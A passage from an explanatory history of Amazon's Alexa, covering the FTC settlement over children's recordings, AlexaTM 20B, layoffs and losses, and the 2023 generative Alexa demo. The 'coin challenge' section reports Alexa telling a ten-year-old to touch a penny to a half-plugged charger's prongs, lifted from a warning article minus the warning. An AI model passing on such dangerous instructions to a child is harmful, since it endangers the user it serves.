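In August 2019 Amazon let customers exclude their recordings from human review, but they had to find and change the setting themselves. Limp later said he should have been more open about when and why people reviewed recordings. In September Amazon added an option to delete recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months, but it still kept them indefinitely by default.

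### The case over children's recordings

By then the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating. Amazon introduced the automatic deletion option two months after the agency's first formal demand for information, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* that the US Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf on May 31, 2023.

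The case centered on a law that lets companies keep personal information from children under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. The government alleged that Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely unless a parent intervened. It also alleged that until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon removed only the sound and kept using the transcript to improve Alexa. The text disappeared from the parent's screen, so it seemed to be gone.

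The government also alleged that 30,000 employees had access to customers' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it. The 30,000 figure is three times the number of people who worked on Alexa and the Echo in late 2018. A separate charge concerned location data from the Alexa app, some of which Amazon failed to delete when customers asked. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and was still finding such errors in early 2022.

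Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it kept children's recordings to let parents review them and to provide and improve its services. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that neither purpose required keeping them forever.

Amazon's research mostly supports the government on this point. The self-learning system used three months of logs. Assuming three seconds per request, a billion requests make more than 800,000 hours of speech, so at Alexa's traffic in late 2019, Amazon could have collected a million hours in about a week. Amazon had a better argument for keeping children's speech, which differs from adults' and was much scarcer, but needing more examples does not explain why it kept transcripts that parents believed they had deleted.

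The two sides settled, and the court approved the terms in July 2023. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. That equaled about half an hour of the company's revenue, which was above $380 billion a year. Amazon also had to delete data from child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep it.

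Samuel Levine, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said that the law does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms." But the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), lets Amazon keep using models that it built before deleting the data. It bars Amazon from using deleted information to build or improve a model. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on whether they were true.

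### The coin challenge

Amazon used customers' speech to train Alexa to recognize and interpret requests, but many of Alexa's answers came from a database of billions of facts, which had grown 20-fold in five years, and from hundreds of other sources. When those failed, Alexa could read out text from a web page.

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl in the United States who had been doing physical exercises from an online video asked an Echo for another challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause an electric shock or a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and stopped her, then described the incident on Twitter.

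Alexa had taken the instruction from an article on the website Our Community Now that warned about the challenge, which had spread on TikTok. Alexa read out the description without the warning. The words matched the girl's request, but the software did not detect that the passage was dangerous or unsuitable for a child. Amazon told the BBC that it had acted quickly to fix the error once it learned of it, and Alexa stopped suggesting the challenge.

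## Layoffs, large language models and a new AGI team, 2020 to 2023

In December 2021, Prasad wrote in Amazon Science's *"Ambient intelligence" will accelerate advances in general AI* that his scientists had trained a language model with billions of parameters, called the Alexa Teacher Model. Such a model learns from a huge amount of text to predict missing or following words, and engineers can then adapt it to many tasks. He explained that the model was impractical for interpreting requests in real time, so his team used it to train smaller models, much as the speech scientists had trained a student model from a teacher. Anyone building a feature or adding a language could start from one of these smaller models and get better results from the same number of labeled examples.

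Alexa AI was thus using its largest language model to improve one step of the existing system. Amazon Science reported in the spring of 2021 that Alexa's worldwide error rate had fallen by more than 24% in a year. Steady gains like this may have made replacing the system seem less urgent.

### Language models before ChatGPT

Mihail Eric (2024), in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System*, described joining Alexa AI as a research scientist in early 2019. His group, later known as the Conversational Modeling team, was meant to bring the latest research into Alexa, and it grew from 2 people to about 20 in two and a half years. He wrote that it built software that drew on outside facts to compose a reply, prototypes of an Alexa that handled more than speech, and Alexa's first large language models, but most of this work never reached customers.

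In August 2022, Alexa AI published a much larger version of the Teacher Model, with 19.75 billion parameters, described in *AlexaTM 20B* (Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The team trained it on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages in 12 languages. The training took 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs. GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

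AlexaTM 20B also differs from GPT-3 in design. GPT-3 processes text in one direction, so each token can draw only on those before it. AlexaTM 20B has an encoder, which processes the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. For 80% of the training, the researchers removed 15% of the tokens from a passage, in runs of about three, and the model had to restore the text. For the other 20%, the model had to continue a document from its first part. The researchers also put about 70% of the text into a spoken format, without capital letters or punctuation, to suit Alexa's transcripts. As Amazon Science's *Alexa Teacher Models* (2022) explains, a user could give the finished model a new task by including a few examples in the prompt, without further training.

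AlexaTM 20B did best at summaries and translation. Given one example, it scored 28.5 on German news summaries, against 12.8 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The score measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. PaLM was slightly ahead on English summaries, at 12.2 to 11.7. In translation from Arabic to Tamil, AlexaTM 20B scored 21.8, against 0.9 for a specialized translation model, but it scored only 0.2 from Japanese to Tamil.

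Soltan and colleagues also reported that the model beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with an average score of 69.2 to GPT-3's 61.2. Much of that lead comes from one of the eight tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored zero on it, although guessing would get about half the answers right. Without that test, the averages are 71.5 and 70.0. Even a narrow lead was a good result for a model with a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

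AlexaTM 20B did poorly on arithmetic word problems, solving 4.7% of them, or 6.0% when prompted to think step by step. The same instruction raised GPT-3's score from 3.3% to 19.0%. The researchers concluded that reasoning needed a larger model. AlexaTM 20B had also been trained to restore and continue text, which is quite different from following instructions in a conversation, as ChatGPT did that November.

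In March 2022, Prasad told Cain (2022), in *Amazon's Alexa is becoming a member of the family*, that he hoped Alexa would one day converse for as long as 20 minutes, the target Amazon had set for the Alexa Prize. He compared Alexa at the time to a child in the early stages of learning.

### Prasad's promotions

Bezos and Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon's cloud business, announced Prasad's promotion to senior vice president in an internal message on July 1, 2021, four days before Jassy succeeded Bezos as chief executive. Amazon confirmed the promotion to GeekWire. The trade publication Voicebot wrongly dates it to 2016 in *Alexa Head Scientist Rohit Prasad Promoted to Lead Alexa Overall*. Voicebot's own podcast page from January 2021, *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI*, calls him a vice president, and Amazon Science still did so that spring. Voicebot probably confused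 the promotion with his appointment as head scientist in 2016.

In the summer of 2022, Alexa's chief operating officer, Debra Chrapaty, left for the restaurant software company Toast, and Tom Taylor, another senior manager, retired. Voicebot reported in November that Prasad, still head scientist, had become the first AI scientist to lead all of Alexa.

In an interview Amazon published about the appointment, Prasad said that use of Alexa had grown by more than 30% in a year and that half of its customers had used their device to shop. The second figure includes anyone who had done so even once, so it does not show that voice shopping had become a habit or covered Alexa's costs.

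### The 2022 layoffs and the losses

On November 15, 2022, Amazon told some employees in Devices and Services that it was eliminating their jobs. Limp wrote to the division the next day that he had consolidated teams and programs because of the uncertain economy, but he did not say how many jobs were cut. Voicebot reported in *The Latest Details on the Amazon Layoffs and the Impact on Alexa*, citing unnamed sources, that much of Alexa's core had lost few or no people.

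In a December interview, Limp said that the cuts affected "well under 2,000 people", split about evenly between Alexa and other teams (Day and Stone, *Amazon devices chief pledges big Alexa bets despite job cuts*). Alexa therefore lost fewer than 1,000 people, or less than a tenth of its staff. About 10,000 remained, roughly the number Limp had given in 2018. Amazon also closed teams that worked on original games and on medical consultations through Alexa.

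Limp acknowledged that the devices business still made no profit. He disputed reports that its operating losses had reached as much as $5 billion, but would not give his own figure.

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal published a higher total, based on internal documents. According to GeekWire, the Journal found that Amazon had lost more than $25 billion on devices between 2017 and 2021, an average of over $5 billion a year. It also reported that Amazon's internal metrics gave an optimistic view of how much Alexa and the Echo contributed to sales elsewhere in the company. Limp may have been thinking of such sales, or of a different period, when he disputed the earlier reports. He gave no figure, so there is no way to tell, and internal documents are better evidence than a general denial.

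The $25 billion loss covered Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells as well as Alexa, according to the Journal, as quoted in Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business*. The same article repeats a former senior employee's remark to the Journal: "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." An Amazon representative, quoted in Newser's *You're Not Using Alexa the Way Amazon Wants* (2024), responded that customers used hundreds of millions of the company's devices and that there was "no greater measure of success".

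### A central team for large models

Limp had tried ChatGPT and similar programs by the time of his December 2022 interview. He said Alexa's question answering was one of the best in the world, if not the best. He said the chatbots were "not there yet" and were expensive to train.

Former employees remembered more alarm inside the company. For *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people who had worked on AI for Alexa. They spoke anonymously because they had signed confidentiality or similar agreements. They said executives suddenly set other projects aside and pressed staff throughout the Christmas period to find generative AI products, which compose text, speech or images. A senior data scientist claimed to have warned directors about the technology in mid-2022 without persuading them to change their plans.

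In August 2023 Jassy put Prasad in charge of a new central team for Amazon's largest language models. *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) quotes Jassy's email, in which he said that several parts of the company had already built such models and that Amazon would now "pool some resources centrally". Prasad reported directly to Jassy and kept some responsibility for Alexa. Daniel Rausch, the vice president for entertainment devices, took over Alexa's product and business teams.

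By September, Prasad was head scientist of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Jassy had moved the work closer to the top of the company but had mostly kept the same people in charge. Former Alexa executives made up almost all of the AGI team's leadership, according to Goldman (2025) in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*.

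### The demonstration of September 2023

On September 20, 2023, Limp demonstrated a new Alexa at Amazon's offices in Arlington, Virginia. He said "Alexa, let's chat" and talked with it about his favorite college football team, Vanderbilt. When he asked for its favorite team, Alexa named the Seattle Seahawks, saying that it was "from Seattle" itself, then answered questions about the team's statistics and game times. Limp stopped several times to speak to the audience and resumed the conversation without the wake word. Alexa also wrote a message to his friends about Vanderbilt's next game.

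Amazon (2023) described the exchange as fast, "just like a real chat between people", but Tech.co's *Thanks to AI, Amazon Alexa Is More Human Than Ever* reported that Alexa was slow to respond.

The software behind the demonstration included a new language model, a speech recognizer that allowed for pauses, and a more expressive voice. Customers who had enrolled their faces could start talking to an Echo with a screen just by looking at it. Amazon also promised that the model would control devices and services through application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed commands one program uses to operate another. A customer could ask Alexa in one sentence to announce the children's bedtime at nine every weeknight, dim the upstairs lights and turn on a fan, and Alexa would set up the routine.

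Controlling devices is harder than conversation because the model has to turn loose wording into an exact command for the right device. In an interview transcribed in Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* (2023), Limp said that people will soon stop using the assistant if they ask for the living room light and the garage light comes on. He promised Echo owners a free preview by the end of the year.

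Amazon did not release the new Alexa widely. A former employee told Goldman that it "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria", the tests a product must pass before launch. Other former employees cited invented answers, occasional toxic language and the difficulty of checking everything the model might output. In June 2024 Amazon said it had been testing the chat feature on small groups of customers, and that details mattered greatly in a product that millions of people had in their homes.

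On November 17, 2023, Rausch told employees that Amazon was cutting "several hundred" more Alexa jobs and ending some projects, partly to concentrate on generative AI, according to AP's *Amazon lays off hundreds in its Alexa division* (2023). Most of the jobs were in the devices division, but a few were held by people working on Alexa products elsewhere, according to a spokesperson cited in BusinessLive's *Amazon to cut 'several hundred' Alexa jobs* (2023).

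### Data and computing power

Eric and Goldman's sources gave similar explanations for Alexa's trouble, but for different periods. Eric, who wrote under his own name, left in July 2021, so he can explain only why Amazon had nothing like ChatGPT ready. Most of what the anonymous sources described happened after ChatGPT came out. Goldman interviewed them over about a month, and Eric published his account the day before her article appeared, so few of them could have been repeating him. But they were all former employees, and at least one had lost his job in the 2023 layoffs. Amazon called their technical details "dated", although many of the sources had left within the previous six months.

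Eric wrote that it took weeks to get internal data for an experiment, because Amazon guarded customer information closely. His team once found that annotators had been mislabeling thousands of examples a day for months. Correcting the labeling scheme would have required a long series of approvals, and the manager responsible had nothing to gain, so Eric's team gave up. Some of the delay in getting data may have been justified, given the US government's later complaint about employees' needless access to recordings.

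Goldman's sources described a shortage of suitable data. Alexa's customers had learned to speak to it in short commands, so billions of requests contained few real conversations, and scientists had to generate artificial ones. A former research scientist said Amazon had trained the new 100-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. For fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, he counted about a million examples, half of them high-quality. Meta had used 10 million. He blamed Amazon's insistence on using its own annotators, who worked slowly.

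The limits on customer data could explain the shortage of fine-tuning examples, where real conversations would have helped most. They cannot explain the smaller number of tokens, because AlexaTM 20B was trained on public web pages, which any company could collect.

Eric also complained that his team sometimes had only ordinary processors to train models that needed GPUs. Amazon trained AlexaTM 20B on 128 GPUs for four months, so the shortage did not affect every team in every year. Two of Goldman's sources said that Alexa later lacked the newest chips, and one said that most of its GPUs were A100s rather than the more powerful H100s. Amazon replied that it had access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon gave a company-wide total and did not say how many chips the Alexa model received.

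### Rival teams and one shared model

Alexa had many small teams, some of them working on the same problem in different cities. Eric wrote that their managers competed to avoid being absorbed by one another and had little interest in cooperating. He had led work on training larger language models, and his team met a group from Amazon's cloud business that was starting a similar project. After several weeks of promises, the two groups worked separately and shared no data or equipment.

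Eric believed that this project could have become "the genesis of an Amazon ChatGPT". His account of the duplicated effort is more convincing than his view of what cooperation would have achieved, because he is judging his own work and because Alexa AI trained a 20-billion-parameter model a year after he left without producing a ChatGPT.

The division into domains caused a technical problem when Amazon tried to use one large model for everything. In the older Alexa, the Music team could usually retrain its own model without affecting the software for lights. A large language model stores what it has learned about music and lights in the same weights. If the Home team fine-tunes it on requests about lamps and the Music team then fine-tunes it on requests for songs, the second round changes weights that the first had set. The Music team's data contains no lamp requests to reveal the damage,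 so the model gets better at music but worse at lamps, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A machine learning scientist from the Home domain told Goldman that this was happening to Alexa, and that fine-tuning for 12 domains at once was "almost a lottery". Each domain also had its own accuracy targets and negotiated separately with the central model team, which took months. Training on examples from every domain together reduces forgetting, but the teams must agree on what data to include and how much weight to give each domain. The scientist is anonymous, and Goldman reports no reply from Amazon to this claim. The claim is plausible, though, because forgetting is a well-known problem and Alexa's structure was likely to cause it.

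### Deadlines and priorities

Eric wrote that managers expected every research project to contribute to a product, usually within a quarter. His team was supposed to do longer-term research, so it had to keep justifying its existence. For one project on open-ended conversation, senior leaders demanded a single score for the quality of a whole conversation. He thought the measure had no scientific basis and its target was almost impossible to reach. The project's managers changed every few months, and Amazon eventually ended it.

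Deadlines became shorter after ChatGPT's release, according to Goldman's sources. One scientist said managers asked for work on the language model within two days or a week. Others complained that nobody would tell them what Amazon planned to launch. A former manager thought Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a time so that timers and lights kept working, but said his superiors wanted to abandon the old one.

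The sources, who were anonymous former employees, also accused Amazon of putting its cloud business first. They said it favored Bedrock, a service for companies building their own AI applications, and Q, a business assistant that used a version of Alexa's language model. They added that privacy concerns kept the Alexa team from using Claude, the model made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. An Amazon spokesperson denied that Alexa had a lower priority than Q, that the two used the same model, and that privacy had ruled out Claude, but declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude.

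### After 2023

In 2025 Amazon released Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models, and by December Claude was answering some of its customers' requests, Goldman reported. On December 17, 2025, Jassy announced in a memo published by Amazon that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. He credited Prasad with creating 12 AI models in two years and handed the AGI team to Peter DeSantis, a longtime cloud executive who would also run chip development and quantum computing. Prasad became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, Hyundai's humanoid robot company, on October 7, 2026, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*.
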